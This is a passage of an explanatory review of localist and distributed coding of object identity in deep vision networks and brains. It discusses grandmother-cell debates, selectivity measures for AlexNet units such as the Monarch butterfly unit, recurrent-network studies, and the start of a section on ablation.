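# Localist and distributed coding of object identity across viewpoints in deep vision networks

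## Localist and distributed codes, and how each is detected

Object recognition is the task of naming what an image shows. It is hard partly because an object looks different from every side. Two cars photographed head-on can look more alike than the front and side of either car. Deep neural networks learn to give the same answer for many views of an object, and researchers study how by examining the numbers a network computes between the image and the answer. In a localist code, one of these numbers stands for a particular car, whatever the viewpoint. In a distributed code, the car corresponds only to a pattern across many numbers, each of which is also part of the patterns for other cars. Neuroscientists and psychologists debated which code brains use long before anyone could test the question in a vision network, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

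### Units, hidden layers and kinds of code

A deep vision network is a stack of layers, each made up of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the layer beneath by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple operation such as setting negative values to zero. The number it passes on for a given image is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right answers. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image to detect the same feature wherever it occurs. The layers between the image and the last layer are called hidden layers.

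The output layer, the last in the network, is localist by design. AlexNet, a 2012 classifier often credited with starting the modern era of the field, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has one output unit for each (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). Its code for a tiger shark is a list with a one in the shark's place and 999 zeros, so a shark unit in that layer is expected. AlexNet's last two hidden layers have 4,096 units each. The dispute over codes is about hidden layers like these, because training determines what their units respond to.

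The standard definitions date from 1986. As Plaut and McClelland (2010) restate them in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, things and units match one to one in a localist code and many to many in a distributed code. A localist unit has a meaning by itself, whereas the activation of a unit in a distributed code means little unless one knows the activations of the other units. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* traces this contrast through several earlier authors. The strict localist case is nicknamed the grandmother cell, after an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Gale and colleagues turn it into a test for units in networks, requiring every activation for one thing to be higher than every activation for anything else.

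A sparse code, in which few units are active for any one image, can be distributed, but it can be mistaken for a localist code because a rarely active unit looks like a specialist. Plaut and McClelland point out that the number of units that respond to a thing is separate from how closely related the things that activate one unit are. A neuron can respond to only one picture in 100 and still take part in the patterns for hundreds of unrelated objects, if there are enough objects.

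A code is also localist only relative to some set of things. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a reading model with one layer of letter units and one of word units. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter occurs in many words. Similarly, in vision, a unit active for all cars and nothing else would be localist for categories but would not help tell one car from another.

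The phrase "a unit for this car" combines three properties that can occur separately. The unit's activation may differ between this car and others, which helps to tell identities apart. Its activation may stay much the same as the car turns, which is called view tolerance, or view invariance if the tolerance is complete. And the unit may respond only to this car. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System* (2010), Freiwald and Tsao found monkey neurons that had some of these properties without the rest. They showed the animals 25 people, each from eight directions. In the most anterior brain area they recorded, some cells fired strongly for just two of the 25 people, at nearly every orientation except the back of the head. Such a cell helps to tell people apart and tolerates rotation, but it is not a grandmother cell because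 it stands for at least two people.

### A toy layer

To compare the alternatives, suppose a hidden layer has four units and the network sees a mug, a kettle and a shoe, each from the front, left, back and right. Each cell below lists the activations for the four views in that order.

| Object | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D | C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 9, 7, 8, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 8, 3 | 6, 1, 6, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
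| Kettle | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 3, 1 | 8, 6, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Shoe | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 6, 1, 6, 1 | 8, 3, 8, 3 | −2, −2, −2, −2 |

Unit A is a grandmother cell for the mug. Its weakest response to the mug is 7 and its strongest response to anything else is 2, so a threshold of 5 separates the mug, seen from any side, from every other object. Unit B responds strongly only to the kettle, and it stops responding when the kettle is turned away from the front view.

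Units C and D hold a distributed code. An activation of 8 or 3 in unit C could come from the mug or the kettle, and a 6 or a 1 from the kettle or the shoe. Unit D is just as ambiguous. But across all twelve images, C − D is 2 for the mug, 0 for the kettle and −2 for the shoe. The next layer can compute this difference because it computes weighted sums, and here the weights are 1 and −1. If the mug's score is C − D, the shoe's is D − C and the kettle's is fixed at 1, the correct object has the highest score in every image. Neither unit is view-tolerant (C drops from 8 to 3 as the mug turns), but the changes cancel in the subtraction.

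A distributed code has the disadvantage of requiring an additional readout step, as *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* notes of its own distributed layer for face identity.

Over the four views, unit C averages 5.5 for the mug, 4.5 for the kettle and 3.5 for the shoe, so a test that compares mean responses would classify it as selective for the mug. If a weighted sum of unit responses is higher on average for one object than for another, at least one of those units must also differ in its mean response, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. A layer from which identity can be read with such a sum will therefore contain identity-selective units, meaning units whose mean response differs between identities, even if its code is wholly distributed, so finding them does not show that the code is localist.

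### Recording, probing and removing units

The most direct method, activation analysis, is to present many images and record each unit's response. It suits networks far better than brains because, as Gale and colleagues observe, one can record every unit in a network for every training image. The record shows which of the images drive a unit, how well its responses to one object are separated from its responses to others, and how much they change with viewpoint. Several formulas summarize this as a single number, but they can give very different values for the same unit. The record doesn't show how the unit would respond to images outside the set. In the toy layer, someone who tested only the mug and the shoe, and only from the front and back, would see unit C give 8 and 8 for the mug against 6 and 6 for the shoe, and would report a grandmother cell. The record also doesn't show whether later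 layers use the unit. Finally, the method assumes that single units are the right thing to examine, but the network may represent features along directions that combine several units.

A linear probe tests a whole layer. Without changing the network, the researcher collects the layer's activations for labelled images and trains a simple classifier to name the object from a weighted sum of them. C minus D is a probe of this kind, with weights found by hand. If the probe still works on views left out of its training, the layer holds identity in a form that carries across viewpoints. But a successful probe does not show how the layer arranges that information, since in the toy layer a probe could find the mug through unit A alone or through C and D without it. One remedy is to train the probe again without the selective units. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability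 Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite recordings from prefrontal cortex in which task variables remained readable from the population after the researchers had excluded the individually selective neurons. Their main warning about probes, however, is that the network may not use the information an outside classifier can extract. Language models, for instance, encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

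Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit. Researchers set the unit's output to zero, run the images again and measure what the network can no longer do. If the toy network identifies the mug by unit A, silencing A would stop it from recognizing the mug and affect no other object, as one would expect from a localist code. If it instead relies on C minus D, silencing A would change nothing, even though A is still a perfect grandmother cell by its activations. Silencing C would make the network mistake the mug for a shoe from the front and back, and the kettle for a shoe from three sides. Ablation can therefore show that recognition depends on a unit, and whether losing that unit affects one object or several. It does not by itself show what the unit contributes. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two as causal relevance and causal role. Other parts of a network can also compensate for a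 silenced unit and hide the effect of losing it.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

In 2005 the idea of a grandmother cell, which most neuroscientists had dismissed, began to seem more plausible. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, so that surgeons could locate the source of their seizures. In a morning session each patient saw about 90 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team then gathered three to eight quite different pictures of each person or thing that had triggered a response, and recorded again using those pictures.

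Of 993 units (single neurons or small clusters of neurons that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. One neuron fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and for none of the other 80 pictures the patient saw. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters of her name. This goes well beyond tolerance of viewpoint, since a written name and a face share no visual features.

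Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things, and half an hour of testing covers a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. If each neuron responded to only one of all the things a person knows, a set of 90 pictures would be very unlikely to include it, so the frequent responses suggest that each neuron responds to many. Plaut and McClelland report that Quian Quiroga's group later estimated 50 to 150 objects per neuron. The Aniston neuron also did not respond when she appeared beside Brad Pitt, which would be unexpected if it signalled her presence.

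Collins and Jin argue in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that recordings are heavily biased against finding grandmother cells, because a neuron that responds to only one category is silent in nearly every session and goes uncounted. After allowing for silent cells, they find the 2005 data compatible with a population that codes for 100,000 or more categories. By their analysis, though, such a population would also need other cells that hold a distributed code of the input.

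The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has made the fullest case for taking localist codes seriously. Bowers's 2009 paper, as quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, defines a localist unit as one that codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. This definition allows the unit to respond weakly to similar things. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers explains that recognition happens when the unit's activity passes a threshold, so the theory predicts that a neuron can fire strongly for one face and weakly for a few others.

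Bowers also proposes that networks learn such units because distributed patterns become ambiguous when several are active at once, a problem known as the superposition catastrophe. In the toy layer, if the mug and the shoe appear together from the front and their activations add, units C and D both reach 14, so the difference is 0 and the readout is wrongly "kettle". Unit A, at 9, still correctly signals the mug. Gale and colleagues describe experiments in which Bowers and others trained recurrent networks, whose activity carries over from one input to the next, to hold several words in memory. Units selective for single letters or words emerged, but not when the training presented letters or words one at a time. This is decent evidence for the explanation, at least in small networks trained on words. It also gives a reason to doubt that a classifier trained on photographs of one object each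 would need localist units.

Plaut and McClelland, two of the researchers behind distributed models of cognition, replied that highly selective responses are not sufficient evidence for Bowers's conclusions. One of his cases was a recording of 850 neurons in which a single cell responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. They argue that the cell may have been responding to a feature that was distinctive among those 27 faces but is common in other faces. Showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. They also think Bowers conflates the question of which units are active for a thing with the question of where knowledge of that thing is stored. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored in the connections of one unit, so removing that unit removes the knowledge. Patterns of activity alone would not reveal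 this, because units for similar words also become partly active.

Their conceptual objection concerns what counts as "one thing". A grandmother is a clear case, but people also recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before and will never see again, or one of the tulips in a vase. There cannot be a unit for each. A single unit for all tulips would treat them as identical even when their differences matter, and units for finer categories would have the same problem. If every tulip ever seen has its own unit and a new one is recognised through all of them together, the knowledge is spread over many units and the code is no longer localist.

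Bowers replied in 2010 that localist theory requires units only for classes of familiar things. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip only if he can identify it among others. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the look of this tulip may come from neurons active at all the other levels of the visual system. This reply refutes the argument from numbers, but it also concedes a lot, because the differences between unfamiliar tulips are then coded by patterns over many neurons, and the localist unit is responsible only for the last step, identification.

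In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) described each face by a list of numbers for its shape and appearance. The list places the face at a point in a space that has, by Caltech's account, 50 dimensions. They then recorded from macaque face cells, temporal lobe neurons that respond mainly to faces. Each cell's firing rate depended on the face's position along one axis through that space. The cell computes a weighted sum, r = c·f + c₀, where r is the firing rate, f is the list of 50 numbers, c is the cell's own list of weights and c₀ is a constant.

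A face can therefore change in 49 of the 50 dimensions without changing the cell's response. Chang and Tsao tested this by constructing faces that looked drastically different but lay at the same point on a cell's axis, and the cell responded identically to them. One such cell cannot identify anybody, but the population can. The researchers used 205 cells, by Scientific American's count, to reconstruct the faces that the monkeys had been looking at. They concluded that face cells do not encode particular individuals.

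Bowers objects that Chang and Tsao ran the wrong experiment, because they showed monkeys the faces of humans the monkeys did not know. The grandmother cell hypothesis is about recognising familiar things, and no version of it predicts that a monkey has a cell devoted to a human stranger. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019), in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, make the same objection to the main body of evidence against such cells. Rossion and Taubert (2017), who take the opposite side, argue in a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper that the idea of one neuron per face is a straw man, because researchers had long explained face recognition by populations of cells.

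I think the logical point is right: a failure to find cells for strangers cannot refute a theory about acquaintances.

Earlier studies of the axis code had used only unfamiliar faces, as She, Benna, Tsao and colleagues acknowledged in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024). They showed macaques pictures and videos of other monkeys daily for at least a month, until 36 faces were familiar, and mixed these with 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Axes accounted for responses to familiar faces just as well as for responses to unfamiliar ones. In two of the three areas, however, the axes differed between familiar and unfamiliar faces. A cell's axis was the same for both kinds of face for about the first tenth of a second, and then its axis for familiar faces rotated.

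This comes close to the experiment that Bowers wanted, and it favours a distributed code for familiar faces too. It does not quite refute a localist code, because She and colleagues fitted axes to cells and did not set out to find a cell exclusive to one individual. It is also compatible with the neurons for Aniston and Berry, which were in a different part of the brain. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues propose that the medial temporal lobe holds mostly invariant codes for memory, while the neocortex represents what things look like.

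The familiarity objection is easier to meet for artificial networks, because the training set is a complete record of what a network could have learned. A search for grandmother cells has to use identities or categories that are in that set and that the network can recognise. Gale and colleagues did this with AlexNet by recording activations only for images it had classified correctly. Tests with new faces or objects are still worth running, but they measure how well a code generalises, so a network could have a unit for every person it was trained to name and still lack one for a stranger.

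## AlexNet's butterfly unit and the measures of selectivity

To look for grandmother cells in AlexNet, Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, which it was trained on, through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded how strongly each of these photographs activated 5,210 hidden units: 233 of the 256 filters in conv5, the last convolutional layer, and 2,738 and 2,239 units from fc6 and fc7, the next two layers, which have 4,096 units each. These two layers are fully connected (hence "fc"), meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the layer beneath. Leaving out the misclassified photographs made localist units easier to find, because a unit could count as localist without responding to butterflies that the network had failed to recognise.

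The experiment tests categories, such as Monarch butterflies or school buses, rather than individual objects. People photographed the butterflies from many sides and distances, but nobody controlled or recorded the viewpoint. If a unit fails to respond to a Monarch, the cause may be the angle, the lighting, or a leaf in front of the wing. The results therefore show how consistently a single unit responds across ordinary photographs of a category, but they do not isolate the effect of rotation. Isolating that effect requires a selectivity score computed over a grid of controlled views, as in later experiments with car models.

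### Five ways to score a unit

How selective a unit appears depends heavily on the formula used to measure selectivity, and Gale and colleagues compared several formulas on the same units. Below, A stands for the photographs of one category and ¬A for all other photographs.

Localist selectivity is the yes-or-no test for a grandmother cell. A unit passes for category A if

min(A) > max(¬A).

Precision considers only the photographs at the top of a unit's range:

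precision = (photographs of A among the 60 that activate the unit most) / 60.

In its original form, this measure relied on people to say what the 60 images had in common, and a unit counted as an object detector if it scored above 0.75. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's category labels instead of human judgements.

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, compares averages. With μ(A) as the mean activation for category A and μ(¬A) as the mean for everything else,

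CCMAS = (μ(A) − μ(¬A)) / (μ(A) + μ(¬A)).

It is 0 when the two means are equal and 1 when nothing outside the category activates the unit at all.

Recall at perfect precision turns the localist test into a matter of degree:

recall at perfect precision = (photographs of A above max(¬A)) / (all photographs of A).

A localist unit scores 1, but a single mislabeled photograph of a butterfly could sharply lower a good unit's score. Gale and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that allows 5% of wrong images above the threshold, and found much the same pattern.

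Informedness comes from signal detection, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. It requires a threshold, above which the unit counts as having responded:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1.

Recall is the share of A above the threshold, and specificity is the share of ¬A below it. The formula equals recall minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of ¬A above the threshold. Gale and colleagues tried every category and threshold for each unit and kept the highest value. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that responds to A no more often than to ¬A scores 0.

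### Unit 1199

None of the units in any layer of AlexNet was localist, although many were highly selective by precision or CCMAS. In fc7, 14 of the sampled units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487, two thirds of the sample, had a CCMAS above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for unit 255 in fc7, which is selective for Monarch butterflies. Only 8% of the Monarch photographs activated that unit more strongly than every photograph of something else did.

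Gale and colleagues examine another Monarch unit, number 1199 in fc6, in more detail. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs, which gives a precision of 0.98. Its CCMAS is 0.92. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Activations for the rest are scattered over the unit's whole range, from a maximum of 95 down to zero, and 72 of the photographs do not activate it at all.

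The table compares this unit with two from the toy layer. Unit A is the grandmother cell for the mug, and unit B responds strongly to the kettle from the front and not at all from the other three sides. For the toy units, precision is based on the single most activating image, since each object has only four images.

| Measure | Toy unit A (mug) | Toy unit B (kettle) | fc6.1199 (Monarch) |
|---|---|---|---|
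| Localist | yes | no | no |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 1 | 0.25 | at most 0.08 |
| Maximum informedness | 1 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The butterfly unit has a higher CCMAS than a perfect grandmother cell because its activation is exactly zero for 596,734 photographs. These zeros lower its mean for everything other than Monarchs to about 1.6, compared with 39.2 for Monarchs. Strong responses to other things hardly affect an average over 720,000 images. If 3,000 more photographs of other things drove the unit to 40, they would outnumber the Monarchs by more than two to one but raise that mean by less than 0.2. Unit B's score of 0.80 illustrates a different weakness that matters for viewpoint. A unit that stops responding when the object turns can still have a high CCMAS, as long as its mean response to everything else is even lower.

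Precision has a simpler defect. It depends on 60 photographs out of 721,536, and the other Monarchs could be anywhere without changing it.

The informedness of 0.82 makes the unit look more selective than its recall at perfect precision does. The unit's activation is zero for 72 Monarchs, so recall at any useful threshold is at most 94%. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, so the false-positive rate at the best threshold is at most 12%. The unit's activation therefore carries a good deal of information about whether an image shows a Monarch, though not enough to identify one reliably on its own.

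### False alarms among 720,000 other photographs

Gale and colleagues also report that over 99% of the images above this unit's best threshold were false alarms. The phrase "false alarm rate" can refer to two very different quantities:

false-positive rate = (non-Monarchs above threshold) / (all non-Monarchs)

share of wrong images = (non-Monarchs above threshold) / (all images above threshold)

The 99% figure must be the share of wrong images, as the paper's description of its results confirms. The definition in the paper's methods reads like the false-positive rate, but a false-positive rate of 99% would mean a specificity of 1%, and informedness could then not exceed 0.01, far below the reported 0.82.

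That share is high largely because Monarchs are rare. There are about 580 photographs of other things for each Monarch, so a unit with a false-positive rate of 10% responds above the threshold to about 72,000 of them. Even if it also did so for all 1,241 Monarchs, 98% of the images above its threshold would show something else. Its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.2% for half of those images to be Monarchs.

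By the same arithmetic, the published figure of over 99% is slightly too high for unit 3290, another Monarch unit, which has the best informedness in AlexNet. Its score of 0.91 means that its false-positive rate is at most 9%, or about 65,000 photographs, so the share of wrong images cannot exceed about 98%. The discrepancy does not affect the argument.

The base rate affects what one should conclude. Consider a unit that responds to 92% of Monarchs and 10% of other images, which gives it the same informedness as fc6.1199. Monarchs would make up fewer than 2% of the images above its threshold on Gale and colleagues' photographs, but 90% on a set with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images. The unit's false-positive rate describes how it responds, while the share of wrong images above its threshold also depends on the mix of images the experimenter chose.

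Still, the lopsided set is the fairer test of a localist code, because AlexNet has to pick out Monarchs from among 1,000 categories. It also shows what the network gains by combining units. If three units each had a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and made their errors independently, all three would respond together to 78% of the Monarchs, or 966 photographs, and to one in a thousand of the other photographs, or 720. The errors of real units overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a layer can identify butterflies well without containing a single unit that does.

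### Synthesised images and bus units

Another popular way to find out what a unit represents is activation maximization, which synthesises images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues used a second network that generates realistic pictures to make 100 such images for each of 3,299 units in conv5, fc6 and the output layer. More than 300 volunteers then looked at panels of these images and judged whether the images in each panel had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, which.

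At least 80% of the raters saw the same object for 59% of the output units, but for only 4% of the units in conv5 and 3% in fc6. When they agreed on an object, it matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph 95% of the time in the output layer, 34% in conv5 and 23% in fc6. The category with the highest CCMAS matched the raters' object even less often in conv5 and fc6, for none of the units in conv5 and 19% in fc6. For unit 183 in conv5, all the raters saw dogs and the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

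The dog example also suggests an objection to comparing the raters' answers with the numerical measures. The raters could answer "dog", but the measures were calculated only for ImageNet's categories, which include more than a hundred dog breeds but not dogs in general. A unit that responded to every dog and nothing else would fail the localist test for each breed, because other breeds would activate it just as strongly.

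Gale and colleagues' check on other networks partly avoids this problem. They chose buses, which ImageNet divides into school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses, and marked all three kinds when plotting each unit's activations. They examined GoogLeNet and VGG-16, two convolutional networks more recent than AlexNet. They used one copy of GoogLeNet trained to classify ImageNet's objects, and a second copy and VGG-16 trained to classify scenes, such as kitchens and forests, from the Places-365 dataset.

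To find candidate bus units they relied on network dissection, a method that tests whether a filter is active at the place in an image where an object appears. It uses 60,000 photographs in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts occurs. The score is called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels where the filter is active and the concept is present) / (pixels where either is the case).

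The method labels a filter a detector if its score exceeds a low threshold of 0.04. If the active region and the bus each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough.

Gale and colleagues took the filter with the highest bus score in each network, so this lenient cut-off cannot explain their results. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, buses activated the filter about three times as strongly as other things on average (72.5 against 22.8), but none of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed a bus. The filter from the other GoogLeNet had a precision of 0.27. VGG-16's filter did best, with a precision of 0.53 and a CCMAS of 0.82, but its precision was still below the 0.75 that had defined an object detector. This is good evidence that a high network dissection score does not imply high selectivity. Three filters and one kind of object are too few to show that these networks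 contain no localist units.

### Is a "detector" a matter of fact or of threshold?

Gale and colleagues conclude that deep convolutional networks for classifying images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is a question of terminology. At one extreme, only a grandmother cell would qualify. A more moderate standard would require some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the threshold set by its top 60 photographs, fc6.1199 has 59 hits and 1,182 misses. At the threshold that maximises informedness, its false alarms far outnumber its hits. Gale and colleagues accept that someone might defend a lower standard, but they think the term "object detector" implies more selectivity than a recall of 8% at perfect precision.

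The activations of fc6.1199 for Monarchs and for other things overlap, and no threshold can separate them, because 72 Monarchs share the value zero with nearly 600,000 other photographs. This rules out a localist code for Monarchs in this unit. Whether the unit counts as a weak detector or no detector at all depends on how one weighs misses against false alarms, and a researcher who wants to know which units help AlexNet recognise butterflies can reasonably be more lenient than one looking for grandmother cells. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that removing the most selective units tends to harm recognition of the matching category more than of others, so the unit's selectivity for Monarchs may help AlexNet recognise them, even though it is far from exclusive.

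The general conclusion goes further than the data in one respect, because the AlexNet test looked only for units that stand for one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Gale and colleagues suggest that fc6.1199 responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. If that feature were a certain orange and black pattern, the unit might be perfectly localist for the pattern and still look like a poor butterfly detector. The test could not have revealed this, because nobody had labelled the photographs for such patterns.

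The sampling is less of a concern. The team left out about 45% of fc7, so they could easily have missed a single localist unit there. If there were ten, the chance of missing all of them would be less than one in a thousand. A handful of undiscovered localist units could not explain how AlexNet recognises 1,000 categories.

### Networks that hold several words at once

Some other networks have hidden units that pass the localist test or come close. Bowers attributes these units to the superposition catastrophe, which in the toy layer made a mug and a shoe together look like a kettle. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) describes an example that Frank Rosenblatt gave in 1961. A network has one unit each for triangles, squares, anything in the upper half of the visual field and anything in the lower half. It can represent either shape alone in either place. When all four units are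 active, however, the triangle could be above or below the square. A unit for each combination, such as "triangle above", would remove the ambiguity.

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues tested whether this ambiguity pushes a network towards localist codes. They gave a recurrent network with 200 hidden units lists of three-letter words, one word at a time, and trained it to activate the output units for all the words together at the end. They measured a unit's selectivity as its weakest response to the preferred item minus its strongest response to any other, min(A) − max(¬A). Activations ranged from 0 to 1, and they called a unit localist if this difference was greater than 0.5.

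According to Martin's summary, networks that learned lists of seven words from a vocabulary of 30 had single units for an average of 21 of the words, provided that the input patterns for different letters overlapped. With a vocabulary of 300, there were more words than hidden units, and units stood for single letters instead of words. The network had no letter units when it learned one word at a time, six on average with lists of three, and 28 with lists of five or seven. The number of localist units thus grew with the number of items the network had to keep distinct, as the explanation predicts. The solution was incomplete, since the network recalled only about 20% of seven-word lists from the larger vocabulary.

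Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, made the task harder by requiring the network to recall the words in the right order, and also tested it on words it had never seen. A network trained on lists drawn from 30 words failed almost completely on new words and had no selective units. One trained on 300 words recalled new words nearly as well as familiar ones. It had 33 units with a gap above 0.1, together covering 23 of the 30 letters, and the gap was above 0.5 for 14 letters. One unit's activation was close to 1 for words containing a k and close to 0 for the rest.

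The researchers argue that a network with a small vocabulary can resolve an ambiguous blend by defaulting to the most likely familiar words, which makes it less accurate on new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit each blend, so the network has to learn separate codes for letters, which it can then combine into new words. To test whether a hard task alone produces localist units, the researchers also trained networks on one word at a time with fewer and fewer hidden units, until learning took 10 million trials. No unit reached a gap of 0.5.

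This result challenges the assumption that generalisation always requires distributed codes, but the evidence from the two studies conflicts for small vocabularies. Lists drawn from 30 words produced many word units in the 2014 study but no selective units of any kind in the later one, so localist units cannot be necessary for holding several words at once.

A failed replication by Martin, who also worked on the AlexNet study, is more damaging. Martin repeated the 2014 task in newer software and reached similar accuracy, but no unit had a gap above 0.5 in either of the first two experiments, and list length made no difference. With the larger vocabulary, where the 2014 study had found the most letter-selective units, Martin found almost none, even by a much weaker criterion. Martin could not get networks to learn with the original combination of settings. Using the original's large random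 starting weights raised the highest gap to 0.47, but list length still had no effect. The superposition catastrophe is a real problem for some codes, but on this evidence recurrent networks can overcome it without localist units, and the units in the earlier studies may depend heavily on how those networks were initialized and trained.

### Shared features and noise

Localist units can also appear in networks that process one input at a time. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten categories. Every string in a category had ones in the same block of 50 positions and was partly random elsewhere. Typically up to 10% of the hidden units became localist for a category.

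These units depended on the shared block. When the researchers switched randomly chosen ones in the block to zeros in each string, the number of localist units fell, reaching zero when they had switched about 40% of them. The categories were still distinguishable, because the block remained denser in ones than the rest of the string, but no feature stayed the same in every member of a category.

Martin found something similar with handwritten digits after giving each digit a marker of four bright pixels in a fixed place at the edge of the image. In networks trained on images with and without these markers, 12 of 30,231 hidden units separated one digit perfectly from all the others, and in each case that digit had a marker. A reliable shortcut therefore makes localist units possible, but most units in the same network still do not become localist.

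Noise from dropout during training also increased the number of localist units. Dropout is a common technique that silences a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. The 2018 networks had an average of 18 localist units without dropout, 21 when it silenced half the hidden layer and 74 when it silenced 90%. Gale and colleagues suggest that a distributed pattern loses some information every time, whereas a single localist unit usually stays intact, and duplicates can take over its function when it does not.

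Most of these networks had to produce a pattern over 50 output units. When the researchers instead gave each category its own output unit, the localist units in the hidden layer nearly vanished. They predicted that localist units would be rare in the layer just before such an output, and AlexNet's fc7 is in that position. AlexNet did use dropout in fc6 and fc7, but at 50%, a level that made little difference in the small networks.

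Bowers favours the explanation that AlexNet lacks localist units because it only has to identify one image at a time, but there are several other possible explanations. Its output layer is already localist, and photographs of a category seldom all share a feature. The recurrent networks were also much smaller than AlexNet, as Gale and colleagues point out. When objects must be recognised from different sides, the lack of a shared feature is probably the most important of these. The front and side of a car may have no visible feature in common, so a localist unit for that car would have to draw on earlier layers that had already made the two views more alike.

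### The same measures in newer networks

Much of the work on newer vision networks still starts from the images that activate a unit most. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) studied four vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. They used a program that labels each unit with the word, from a list of 20,000 English words, that best fits its most activating images. Colours dominated the labels in the first layers, where 19 units in one network were labelled "green", and objects, animals and plants became common in later layers. They kept only the labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 320 of the 768 units.

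This is useful for comparing layers but, like precision, it doesn't account for members of a category that fail to activate the unit. A program of this kind would very likely label fc6.1199 "butterfly", because it would leave out the 72 Monarchs that produced zero activation. The labels therefore don't show whether any unit in a vision transformer is localist for an object.

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, confirmed that the choice of formula matters beyond AlexNet by applying four common measures of face selectivity to a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. One measure, much like CCMAS, is based on the ratio of the response to faces to the response to other things. It classified up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective. The other three, which take account of how much the responses vary, classified at most 3%. When Lado and Dobs scored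 whole filters instead of units at single positions, one of those three measures classified the largest share as face-selective, up to 35%.

They then used each measure to choose 96 filters and trained linear probes to distinguish 100 people using those filters' activations. The probes did about equally well for every measure. In this network, at least, which filters counted as selective for faces depended on the measure, but each set of filters held about the same amount of information about whose face it was.

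## What removing single units does to recognition

Ablating a unit can show whether a network uses it, which selectivity scores do not. In 2018, two teams ablated units in image classifiers. One found that highly selective units matter no more than others, while the other found that losing a single selective unit can badly damage recognition of a category. Both results hold, because a severe loss for one category almost vanishes in an average over hundreds of categories.

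These experiments all tested recognition of categories, such as bedrooms and ski resorts, rather than of one object across controlled views. As with the Monarch photographs, nobody recorded the viewpoints, so each accuracy figure combines results from different views. Silencing a view-tolerant unit for one car should harm recognition of that car from every side, whereas silencing a unit like B in the toy layer should harm recognition of only one view. Accuracy for a whole category cannot distinguish these two cases.

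### Selectivity and average accuracy

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied three networks: a fully connected network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time by holding its activation at zero for every image. In the convolutional networks, this meant zeroing a filter's output at all positions.

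They measured the damage as the rise in the network's loss on test images. The loss is the number that training is designed to reduce, and it grows when the network gives wrong or low-confidence answers. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the damage and each unit's selectivity for its preferred class, measured with the same formula as CCMAS. The correlation is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage, −1 if it always does less, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

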